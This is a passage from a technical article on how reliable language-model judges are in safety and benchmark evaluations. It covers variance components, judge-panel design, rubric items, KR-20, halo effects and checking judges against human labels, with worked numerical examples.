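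The sum is still enough to plan another evaluation that grades each response once, because the formula then divides both variances by the same number, P × J. But it can't show whether repeated gradings would help.

A pilot with only one judge loses more, because it can't separate V(model × judge) from V(model).

### A worked example

Suppose a pilot gives these invented variances for a 1 to 5 harm scale: 0.20 for models, 0.60 for model × prompt, 0.05 for model × judge, and 0.90 for model × prompt × judge and variation between repeats combined. With one judge scoring each of 100 prompts once, the error variance is 0.60/100 + 0.05 + 0.90/100, or 0.065. The reliability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.065), or about 0.75.

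| Design | Gradings per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 100 prompts | 100 | 0.065 | 0.75 |
| 1 judge, 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.80 |
| 2 judges, 100 prompts | 200 | 0.036 | 0.85 |
| 5 judges, 60 prompts | 300 | 0.023 | 0.90 |
| 5 judges taking turns, 100 prompts | 100 | 0.025 | 0.89 |

With 1,000 prompts, almost all the remaining error is the 0.05 for model × judge. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this term, so reliability with a single judge can't exceed 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 0.80. Adding a second judge to the original 100 prompts raises reliability above 0.80 with a fifth as many gradings as the 1,000-prompt design.

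An evaluator who used only one judge wouldn't detect the ceiling, because Cronbach's alpha counts that judge's favouritism as part of the true score. For the table of models and 100 prompts, alpha would be about 0.94 instead of 0.75.

Repeated grading adds very little here. If the model × prompt × judge interaction made up 0.60 of the 0.90 and noise made up the other 0.30, grading everything three times would raise the first design's reliability only from 0.755 to 0.760.

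If every judge grades every response, the best ratio of prompts to judges is V(model × prompt) / V(model × judge). This ratio is 12 in this example, so the fourth row has 60 prompts and 5 judges. Anand's calculations for real data also favour spreading the budget across prompts and judges. For MT-Bench, the general conversation questions from the previous section, the best use of 120 gradings per model was 30 prompts and 4 judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 prompts and 10 judges. Having each judge grade each response only once was best at every budget Anand tried.

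The design in the last row of the table needs even fewer gradings. Five judges each grade 20 of the 100 prompts, and the same judge grades every model's response to a given prompt. This takes no more gradings than using one judge, but the model × judge error falls to a fifth. Zhu and colleagues call this rotation CyclicJudge, and prove that it is the best way to use a fixed panel and a fixed number of gradings if each judge's bias is a constant offset.

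In a test on MT-Bench with five gradings per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resampled evaluations when one randomly chosen judge did all the grading. This fell to 27% when all five judges graded a single response, and to 20% when the judges were rotated over five different responses.

Testing a model against a pass mark requires more judges than comparing models does. If the variance in overall harshness between judges is 0.15, the standard error of one model's mean score, based on one judge and 100 prompts, rises from 0.25 to at least 0.46.

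### The smallest detectable difference

Unlike reliability, the minimum detectable difference doesn't depend on how much the models differ. It puts the error into points on the scale:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because the difference between two models' scores includes the errors in both scores. In the worked example, the smallest detectable difference with one judge and 100 prompts is 0.71 points. Adding more prompts, however many, would lower this only to 0.62, while using two judges with 100 prompts lowers it to 0.52.

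An observed gap of 0.71 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a true gap of 0.71 would produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the multiplier has to be 2.8 instead of 1.96, so the gap has to be about 1.0.

These figures also apply only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges. If the evaluator claims only that this judge scores one model higher, the model × judge term drops out and the minimum falls from 0.71 to 0.34.

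A pilot estimates the minimum detectable difference much better than it estimates reliability, because reliability depends on V(model), which is estimated from only the few models in the pilot, whereas the formula for the minimum detectable difference doesn't include V(model). In Anand's data, the minimum detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% either way, while the interval for V(model) was wider than the estimate itself.

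### Single-judge ceilings on real benchmarks

Anand's study, with about 350,000 ratings, is the largest discussed here that applies these formulas to language-model judges. Nine judges scored responses from 42 systems (14 models, each in three configurations), rating each response three times on a 0 to 5 scale. The prompts came from three general chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set Anand built by keeping only prompts on which systems' scores differed a lot.

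Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the six current models as the main panel. The table shows both panels. The numbers of judges are calculated for 30 prompts with three gradings each, and the minimum detectable differences are calculated for one judge from the panel of nine grading 30 prompts once.

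| Prompt set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 | 0.58 |
| Anand's screened prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 | 0.71 |

When reliability is estimated from all nine judges, a single judge cannot reach 0.8 on any of the four prompt sets, however many prompts are used, but when it is estimated from only the six current judges, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of them. If judges favour different models, adding prompts can raise a single judge's reliability only up to a limit. That limit depends on which judges the evaluator would consider using, so a published reliability coefficient should come with a list of the judges used to estimate it.

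The ceilings also depend on what counts as a system. With nine judges, the MT-Bench ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404 when the systems are the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and configuration. Anand estimates that one judge would put two neighbouring systems from the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and that three judges would hardly do better. Those neighbours were only about 0.01 points apart, so no practical design would separate them.

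Extra judges help only if they differ enough from each other. The copy reached through another provider disagreed with its original at most 5% as much as distinct models disagreed with each other. In a separate panel of open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Five versions of one company's model therefore count as fewer than five judges in the formula.

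A more reliable ranking is not necessarily much more accurate. On a set of summaries that experts had rated, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the largest designs did not raise it further.

### Changing the question the judge answers

Changing the instructions can help more than adding judges. Anand regraded MT-Bench responses with the benchmark's own template, which has a 1 to 10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. Replacing the generic 0 to 5 rubric with this template, while keeping the same systems, prompts and judges, raised the single-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

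The template, the scale and the reference answers changed together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Harm ratings usually have no reference answer, so if the reference answers produced most of the gain, a safety evaluator shouldn't expect the same gain from a longer scale.

The comparison also shows why a reliability just below the ceiling is a poor target. In the data as first collected, the ceiling was 0.804, and one judge needed 860 prompts to reach 0.8. After Anand matched the two sets of data, the ceiling fell to 0.798, so no number of prompts could achieve 0.8. A target of 0.75 is much more stable and requires either two judges with 30 prompts or one judge with 77.

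In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of scoring each one. Anand tested this with 12 systems, four judges and 24 prompts, comparing each system with a fixed baseline model. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, and the low end of its interval, 0.934, was above every ceiling for scored responses in the nine-judge panel. Part of the gain probably arises because judges who use the scoring scale differently can still pick the same winner.

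Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge was given their response first. This position bias varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so an evaluator can't remove it by subtracting a constant. Running every comparison in both orders balances it out but doubles the number of judgments.

Small differences can be undetectable even when the coefficient's ceiling is 0.986. With the order balanced, the smallest difference in win rate detectable with one judge and 500 prompts is 10.1 points, and unlimited prompts would only lower it to about 9. The coefficient is high because the systems' win rates ranged widely, from 10% to 87%.

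A judge's choice between two responses can also be unstable. Yagubyan found that judges still picked winners between responses whose average scores barely differed, and that many of these choices flipped when the judge repeated the comparison. Pairwise comparison is therefore better for ranking models over many prompts than for making decisions about one response.

Win rates have a further problem for safety because they only compare a model's harmfulness with the baseline's. If both models give a usable recipe for poisoning a dog, one of them still wins. An evaluator who needs to know how often a model gives harmful responses has to keep an absolute score, perhaps alongside pairwise comparisons.

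### How published improvements compare

Anand also collected the improvements that papers report on benchmarks scored by language models. He could convert 60 of them to a 0-to-5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points, below all four minimum detectable differences in the table. The fairest comparison uses the 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest difference detectable with one judge and the benchmark's full 80 questions.

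Some of the 17 improvements may still be real, because the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel, which includes weak and outdated members, and applies to claims that should hold whichever judge does the scoring. Still, few readers care whether a model is better only according to one particular judge. Among 53 improvements reported as win rates, the median was 7.0 points, less than the position bias, and 37 were too small for one judge to detect with a benchmark's usual number of prompts.

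Most papers don't give enough detail for such a check. Anand found 628 papers that use language-model judges and had a language model code a random sample. Among those that compared systems, 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, 39% specified the judge's version and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated. (The paper bases these percentages on 227 papers in one place and 92 in another.) A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers mostly agreed with it, but counted more papers as reporting uncertainty, about 67%.

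### Essay scoring

Education researchers used generalizability theory on essay markers long before language models existed, and some now apply it to both human and model markers. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had 30 students of Chinese each write two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two tasks of each type and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for the models. A third rater improved reliability little in either case.

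The objects of measurement here are students, and the tasks correspond to prompts. For the emails, the models' ratings had a variance of 0.345 for students, 0.433 for student × task, 0.021 for student × rater and 0.396 for the rest. The reliability of a rating depends on what it is meant to measure. Two models' ratings of the same email task would correlate at (0.345 + 0.433) / 1.195, or 0.65. As a measure of how well a student writes emails in general, one rating of one email has a reliability of 0.345 / 1.195, or 0.29, because how well a student did varied from task to task.

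More emails would help with that, but more raters would hardly help. On MT-Bench, there were too few judges. An evaluator can't know whether a task needs more items or more judges without running a pilot on it.

The comparison between people and models also differs between the two studies. On the expert-rated summaries, Anand found that language-model judges disagreed much less than the human experts about which systems were better, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite for students. The models in the essay study were older, and some were weak, while Anand warns that the summary task probably makes language models look better than they are.

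*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives variances for a case closer to rating single responses. Several language models each scored 977 essays from a Brazilian exam three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance was 14,552 for essays and their topics, 4,048 for the judges' overall harshness, 3,471 for the judge × essay interaction and 1,877 for differences between repeats. For ranking essays, one rating has a reliability of 14,552 / (14,552 + 3,471 + 1,877), or 0.73. Three ratings from the same judge would raise it to 0.78, and one rating from each of three judges would raise it to 0.89.

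If the essays had to reach a fixed mark, differences in harshness between judges would also count as error, and the reliability of one rating would be only about 0.61. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human markers and the harshest 189 points below them.

### Evidence from safety ratings

Anand's ceilings come from benchmarks of general quality, so a safety evaluator can't learn from them how large V(model × judge) is for harm. Judges might agree more about harm, because refusals are easy to recognise, or less, because developers train their models on different safety policies. Existing studies of safety ratings only partly resolve this.

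Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran a pilot and a decision study on 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, disagreements between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, judges' different reactions to the wording for 12.4%, and repeats for less than 0.5%.

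Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many gradings as the basic design. Using three judges, all five wordings and eight repeats would take 120 times as many gradings as the basic design and cut the standard error by only about another 5%.

These results apply to the average safety score and not to differences between models. Judge leniency, the largest source of error, would cancel out in a comparison that used the same judges throughout. Messing didn't estimate the model × judge interaction, so the study gives no upper limit on the reliability achievable with a single judge.

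Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the judge in conversations about eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. They also varied the auditor, a third model that plays the user and probes the target. The targets were three sizes of one model, each in a normal version and a version with its refusals removed. Each factor's share of the variance, after setting aside what the other two explained, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (Shares calculated in this way needn't add up to 1.)

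The auditor matters because it changes what the target responds to. A very strong auditor made all the normal models fail, which erased the differences between them. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when comparing models, but their analysis lacks the model × judge term needed to test this.

Their advice to run everything ten times rests on a weak calculation. They compared averages of some of the ten runs with the average of all ten, and the typical gap for a scenario's score fell from 8.3 points out of 100 with one run to 0.9 with nine. But the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average, and this overlap alone predicts a fall to 0.9. A ten-run score would typically differ by about 2.8 points from the average of a very large number of new runs.

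Two tables of published means allow a rough estimate of the missing ceiling. Zhu and colleagues had five judges score five models on MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions judged partly on safety, and the means give a ceiling of about 0.74. That seems low given that four of the five judges ranked the models identically, but much of the model × judge variance comes from differences in how widely the judges spread their scores. The best and worst models were 3.1 points apart under Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.8 apart under Qwen 2.5 7B. An evaluator who cares only about the ranking could put the judges on a common scale first, which would raise the ceiling.

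*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models for robots understand and respond to risks, had three judges score the same responses from five models. No model's score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points when the judge changed. On one of the benchmark's two sets of tasks, the mean scores give a ceiling of 0.99, or 0.91 without the weakest model, which scored far below the rest. The judges had reference answers, which probably made agreement easier than it would be on an open question about harm.

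Both estimates come from five models, so they are imprecise, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 shows how much one outlier can inflate an estimate. A pilot for a harm rubric should use target models about as close in safety as the ones the evaluator wants to compare.

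## Replacing one rating with several rubric items

Regrading, extra judges and extra prompts all use the same question, but an evaluator can also ask the judge several narrower questions about each response and add up the answers. Education researchers call a rubric with one overall mark holistic and one with separately scored parts analytic. An analytic rubric gives each response several item scores, so the evaluator can compute Cronbach's alpha after grading each response only once.

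### Splitting a harm rating into yes/no items

The 1 to 5 harm scale from the first section combines several judgments. An evaluator could replace it with four yes/no items:

- Does the response refuse the request?
- Does it name a specific substance, amount or step that someone could use to do the harm?
- Is that information accurate?
- Does it warn against the harm?

The total measures harm only if a point on any item indicates more harm. A response therefore gets one point each for being specific, being accurate, not refusing, and not including warnings. The dog response refuses, names chocolate and xylitol, is right about both, and tells the user to keep them away from the fence, so it gets 2 out of 4. Two readers who would have disagreed over whether to rate it 1 or 3 would probably answer all four questions the same way. They might still disagree about how much each answer should count.

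Yes/no items are also easier to define than levels. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a set of language models, reports using yes/no rubrics for some criteria because five levels were too fine even for human experts to apply accurately. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark, requires each rubric item to be clear, measurable, independent of other items, and limited to testing one thing.

The accuracy item breaks the last of these rules, because a response with no specific information has nothing to be accurate about. Here are invented scores for 200 responses:

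| Kind of response | Number | Doesn't refuse | Specific | Accurate | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and warns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses without a warning | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses and warns, but gives accurate details | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Complies with wrong details and no warning | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Complies with accurate details and a warning | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
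| Complies with accurate details and no warning | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

KR-20, the form of alpha for yes/no items, is 0.85. But among the 80 responses that contain specific details, it is 0. The whole 0.85 comes from the difference between responses with details and responses without them, which the evaluator could have measured with one question. (An evaluator who forgot to reverse the items on refusal and warnings would get −0.49.)

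Switching to an analytic rubric can also make a judge harsher or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, eleven judges marked the same Brazilian exam essays with a single overall score and with five separate ones. The change in rubric moved the marks by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. An evaluator who changes rubrics therefore shouldn't compare new totals with old ratings.

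### What KR-20 measures

Zhu tested whether KR-20 on a judge's verdicts measures the judge, using 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built each answer to include some of them and omit the rest. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a similar sentence that had different content, so that a judge couldn't rely on topic alone. Having built the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every item.

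Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer once. For 30 answers, its output didn't contain ten readable verdicts, which left 180 answers to 13 questions. The judge got 4.72% of the remaining verdicts wrong, nearly always by crediting an answer with a claim it didn't make. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve it never mentioned.

KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A scorer that made no mistakes would therefore get almost the same value as the judge, so 0.52 does not show that the judge's reliability is mediocre.

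The coefficient is low because of how Zhu built the answers. An answer that contained one claim was only slightly more likely to contain another, so the correct verdicts on pairs of items had an average correlation of 0.098. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.52 for ten such items.

The near-perfect match between the two coefficients is partly luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. Instead, 46 of its 85 errors were in three questions. This clustering made the item scores more correlated, which raised KR-20 to 0.52.

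Zhu also simulated answers and judges. Each simulated answer had its own chance of containing any given claim, drawn from a range centred on 50%. With a spread of 0, every answer had the same chance, and with a spread of 0.8 the chances ran from 10% to 90%. The simulated judge then got a fixed share of verdicts wrong at random. The table gives the average KR-20:

| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
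|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

In the 4.72% column, only the make-up of the answers varies, and a short calculation shows why KR-20 varies with it. If s is the spread and e is the error rate, two items correlate at

r = (s² / 3) × (1 − 2e)²

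The first factor, s²/3, depends only on the answers, and the second depends only on the judge. The first is the covariance between two items, s²/12 (the variance of a uniform range of width s), divided by the variance of a yes/no item, 1/4. KR-20 reflects the product of the two factors, so they can't be recovered from it separately. For example, a spread of 0.6 with 10% errors and a spread of 0.8 with 20% errors both give r = 0.077, and hence a KR-20 of about 0.45, although the second judge makes twice as many mistakes.

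Zhu therefore recommends computing every coefficient twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on reference labels for the same responses. If the two values are close, the coefficient mostly describes the responses. If the judge's value is clearly higher, its errors probably move together across items; if clearly lower, they are probably scattered. Close values don't prove that the judge is accurate, since the effects of the two kinds of error can cancel out, as they did here. To measure accuracy, the evaluator needs the judge's error rates on each item. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so those five should be rewritten first.

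In a safety evaluation, people would supply the reference labels. Their errors are also correlated, so the comparison would be less clean than Zhu's.

The experiment used one judge, and with only 13 question clusters the difference between the two coefficients could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to +0.07. The answers repeated the checklist claims word for word, so the task was more like finding a sentence than assessing harm, and real rubrics would probably produce more errors. Counting every unreadable verdict as wrong would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. These limitations don't affect the argument about spread, which follows from the formula for KR-20.

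### Two statistics for pass marks

Many evaluators only need to know whether a response passes. Two older statistics look as if they give the accuracy of that decision without any reference labels. With a pass mark of five items out of ten, Zhu found:

| | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass/fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
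| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

Both statistics are far below the judge's true accuracy, and both give a lower value to a scorer that makes no mistakes.

The dependability index compares how far the responses' true scores and observed scores lie from the pass mark, using squared distances. Livingston-Lewis accuracy, unlike the index, is a share of decisions, but it treats the ten items as a sample from a larger set of possible items. It estimates how often a response's result on these ten matches the result it would deserve on the whole set, so it falls short of 1 even when the ten items are scored perfectly. This is useful for an exam with interchangeable questions, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge applied these particular items correctly needs reference labels.

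### The halo effect

A judge's errors on different items can also be correlated because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in human ratings in 1920. A judge that answers all four harm items in one reply might take a polite, careful tone as a sign of safety, then overlook an accurate dose and credit a warning that isn't there.

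Halo raises alpha but makes the total a worse measure of harm. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1, and real differences in harm give every pair of items a covariance of 0.3. Alpha is then 0.63, and 63% of the total's variance reflects harm. Now suppose the judge's general impression, unrelated to harm, adds the same error, with a variance of 0.3, to all four items. Alpha rises to 0.77, but only 39% of the total's variance now reflects harm.

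Halo is hard to measure because good essays really are good in several ways at once, and harmful responses are often harmful in several ways. The essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* used a statistical model to remove each essay's overall quality, each judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty, then correlated what was left. The twelve judges' leftover scores correlated across the five criteria at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

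Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli had planned to compare the audit's figure with the average for trained human raters, which was 0.15. The comparison suggested more halo in language models than in people, but the human raters had marked English essays on different criteria. When the judges scored those essays on the same criteria, they showed less halo than the human raters. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

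Sunkavalli ran this second comparison after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved. The halo figures for the same human raters also changed a lot, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to people alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to people and judges together. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable. The audit gives good evidence that judges' item scores have something in common beyond overall quality, but no good evidence that this problem is worse in judges than in people.

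Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found even more overlap between criteria in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). They had four judges compare models' answers with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. In a single reply, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one.

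Some of this overlap may be real, because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A model that struggles to write a coherent sentence will do badly on correctness, completeness and style.

Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, but Feuer and colleagues computed it with the benchmark's questions as the items, as in the earlier table of models and prompts. A high alpha for style, for example, means that the models rank similarly on style from one question to the next. This could happen even if the judges confused style with correctness.

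They also tested how well the five scores predicted the overall verdict. The scores left 26% of its variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges don't follow their rubrics. However, the instructions told the judge to weight the criteria differently for each question, which a formula with fixed weights can't capture. This explains part of the gap but is unlikely to account for 90%. An evaluator who wants the overall result to follow from the items should calculate it from them instead of asking the judge for a separate verdict.

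Safety was the hardest criterion to score. GPT-3.5 gave no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons, often because it wrote that safety didn't apply. The accuracy item in the harm rubric is similarly hard to apply to refusals. Scoring "not applicable" as 0 is convenient, but it produced much of the 0.85 in the invented data.

Checking each item against human scores doesn't rule out halo either. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), language models scored second-language learners' writing. GPT-4.1's overall score correlated at 0.93 with the human scores for complexity, higher than the 0.85 for its own complexity score. A judge can therefore agree well with people on an item while measuring only general quality, particularly if the human scores for different items are closely related.

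### One request per item or one for all

The obvious remedy is to send each item to the judge in a separate request, so that its other answers aren't in the context. In Sunkavalli's audit, this cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same essays, and halo fell for five of the six. The test wasn't part of the original plan and covered only 125 essays, but the effect is large.

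Grading several items in one request also changes some individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading items together with grading them separately, using medical conversations with up to ten yes/no items each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of items, but all verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Repeating the grading with the same method gave at least 98% agreement, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes.

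It is less clear that separate requests make the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent low-cost judges on nine sets of human-labelled texts, sending the rubric items either separately or all in one request. Only 2 of the 27 differences in accuracy were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both favoured the single request, by about 6 percentage points, and both came from the same set of learners' essays, on which the judges were rarely right with either method. Individual verdicts still changed between the two methods. For the OpenAI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% differed, compared with 14% between two identical runs on a smaller sample.

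These results are compatible with the audit's. Two methods can make the same number of errors while one spreads them more evenly across responses, and alpha depends on that spread. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, so their study can't show whether this happened.

Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring some criteria separately. The scores changed a lot but the ranking of models barely changed, and they conclude that scoring everything at once didn't cause the problems they found. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because a bias towards the same models under both methods would also leave the ranking unchanged.

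Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests when they judged each rubric item separately, but this cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the three judges, mainly because the judge has to write its reasoning about each item either way.

An item on its own can lose context the judge needs. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited good responses to break particular rules. Judges were better at detecting the violations when they saw each rule under its broader heading than in a flat list. A separate request about accuracy should therefore still state that the rubric is about harm and specify which information has to be accurate.

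Separate grading requests also can't remove an error that the judge makes every time it reads the response. If the judge mistakes a user's real request for fiction, it will probably do so in all four grading requests. An evaluator can measure the effect of grading the items together by scoring a sample of responses both ways. If alpha is 0.85 with one grading request and 0.70 with four, the higher figure is partly due to grading the items together.

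### Whether the items should agree

A high alpha is desirable only if the items are supposed to measure the same thing. Psychologists call such items reflective because they all reflect the same underlying trait. For example, a rubric for how usable poisoning instructions are might ask whether the amounts are right, the steps are in order and a beginner could follow them. More usable instructions should score higher on all three items, so a low alpha would suggest that some items are badly worded or badly scored.

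Other items are the components of an index. Psychologists call these formative, because together they form the thing being measured. A household's spending is the sum of rent, food and travel, and rent belongs in the total even if it doesn't correlate with travel. Types of hazard are similar. Feuer and colleagues point out that even "harmlessness" covers harms from accidental offence to incitement to violence. There is no particular reason to expect a response that reveals someone's home address to contain advice on weapons as well.

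Suppose a rubric has five hazard types, each occurring in 4% of responses, and no response contains more than one. The item variances add up to 0.192 and the variance of the total is 0.16, so KR-20 is 5/4 × (1 − 0.192 / 0.16), or −0.25. Even a judge that made no mistakes would get this value. If an evaluator tried to raise it by deleting the items that correlate least with the rest, the rubric would no longer count those hazards as harm.

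An index can still be reliable or unreliable, but the evaluator has to measure the reliability of each component separately, by regrading or with a second judge. If errors in different components are unrelated, then

reliability of the total = 1 − sum of (item variance × (1 − item reliability)) / variance of the total

If each of the five hazard items has a reliability of 0.80, the total has a reliability of 1 − 0.192 × 0.20 / 0.16 = 0.76, even though KR-20 is negative.

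The four harm items are closer to an index than to repeated measures of one trait. A warning doesn't make poisoning instructions less accurate, and a refusal doesn't remove the details that follow it. Adding up the items without weights is also questionable, because a missing warning then counts as much as an accurate dose.

With a cutoff of 3, the total flags 60 of the 200 invented responses. A rule that flags every response with specific and accurate details also flags 60, but only 40 responses are flagged by both. The total flags the 20 responses that confidently give wrong instructions and misses the 20 that refuse while giving accurate details, like the dog response. The KR-20 of 0.85 doesn't show which rule is better, because that depends on what the evaluator means by harm. Neither rule accounts for how much a response adds to what most dog owners already know, so the rubric probably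 needs a fifth item.

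## Checking the judge against human labels

To establish whether a judge's scores are right, an evaluator needs human reference labels, which are scores people give to a sample of the same responses. Regrading, extra judges and longer rubrics can't establish this.

### Collecting the labels

The sample should include responses from every target model and from the whole range of judge scores. It must include responses that the judge passed, because any harm the judge missed is among them. High scores are usually rare, so a purely random sample consists mostly of refusals. A random sample of 50 of the 200 invented ratings in the first section would include only two or three 5s.

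If people label a larger share of the responses the judge flagged than of those it passed, the evaluator has to weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 200 responses, and people label all 50 plus a random 50 of the other 150. They find harm in 40 of the flagged responses and 2 of the passed ones. Without weighting, the judge seems to have caught 40 of 42 harmful responses, or 95%. But each labelled response that it passed represents three, so the judge probably missed about 6 and caught 40 of 46, or 87%.

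Several qualified people should independently score each response using the judge's rubric, without seeing the judge's score or the target model's name. If the evaluator uses some of these labels to improve the judge, the final comparison should use different ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives this advice for choosing a judge's cutoff, and it applies equally to rewriting the rubric.

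### When people disagree

Before comparing the judge with people, the evaluator should measure how well the people agree with one another. Random mistakes in the labels make a judge look worse than it is, especially when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the judge makes no mistakes, and a person mislabels 5% of responses at random. The person will label 140 responses harmful, but the judge will flag only the 95 of them that really are, so it will seem to miss 32% of the harm. If three such people label every response and the majority decides, the apparent miss rate falls to about 6%.

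A majority vote doesn't help when people disagree for consistent reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists rated the responses on eight 5-point scales. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale.

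The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the limits of an AI clear. One gave 92% of responses a 2 because they required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI for a high score. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. A judge that matched the average of those two scores, 3, would follow neither psychiatrist's standard.

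One psychiatrist's ratings on both harm scales averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, so range restriction may explain some of the low coefficients, but it can't explain such a consistent two-point gap.

Some responses also have more than one defensible score. A labeller might consider both a 1 and a 3 reasonable for the dog response. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a form that allows only one answer doesn't record this. If people tend to choose one reasonable score and the judge tends to choose the other, they appear to disagree.

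In a test of five commercial language models as toxicity judges, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Labellers can avoid the problem by marking every answer they consider reasonable.

### Correlation, agreement and error rates

Correlation measures whether the judge ranks responses as people do, while agreement measures whether it gives the same scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared judges' scores with human ratings of 1,000 conversations and found that the scores broadly followed the ratings but tended to be too high.

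Neither measure shows how much harm the judge misses. That requires two error rates, usually stated as their opposites:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes.

Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report results for two judges on the same 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. The kappas are calculated from their counts.

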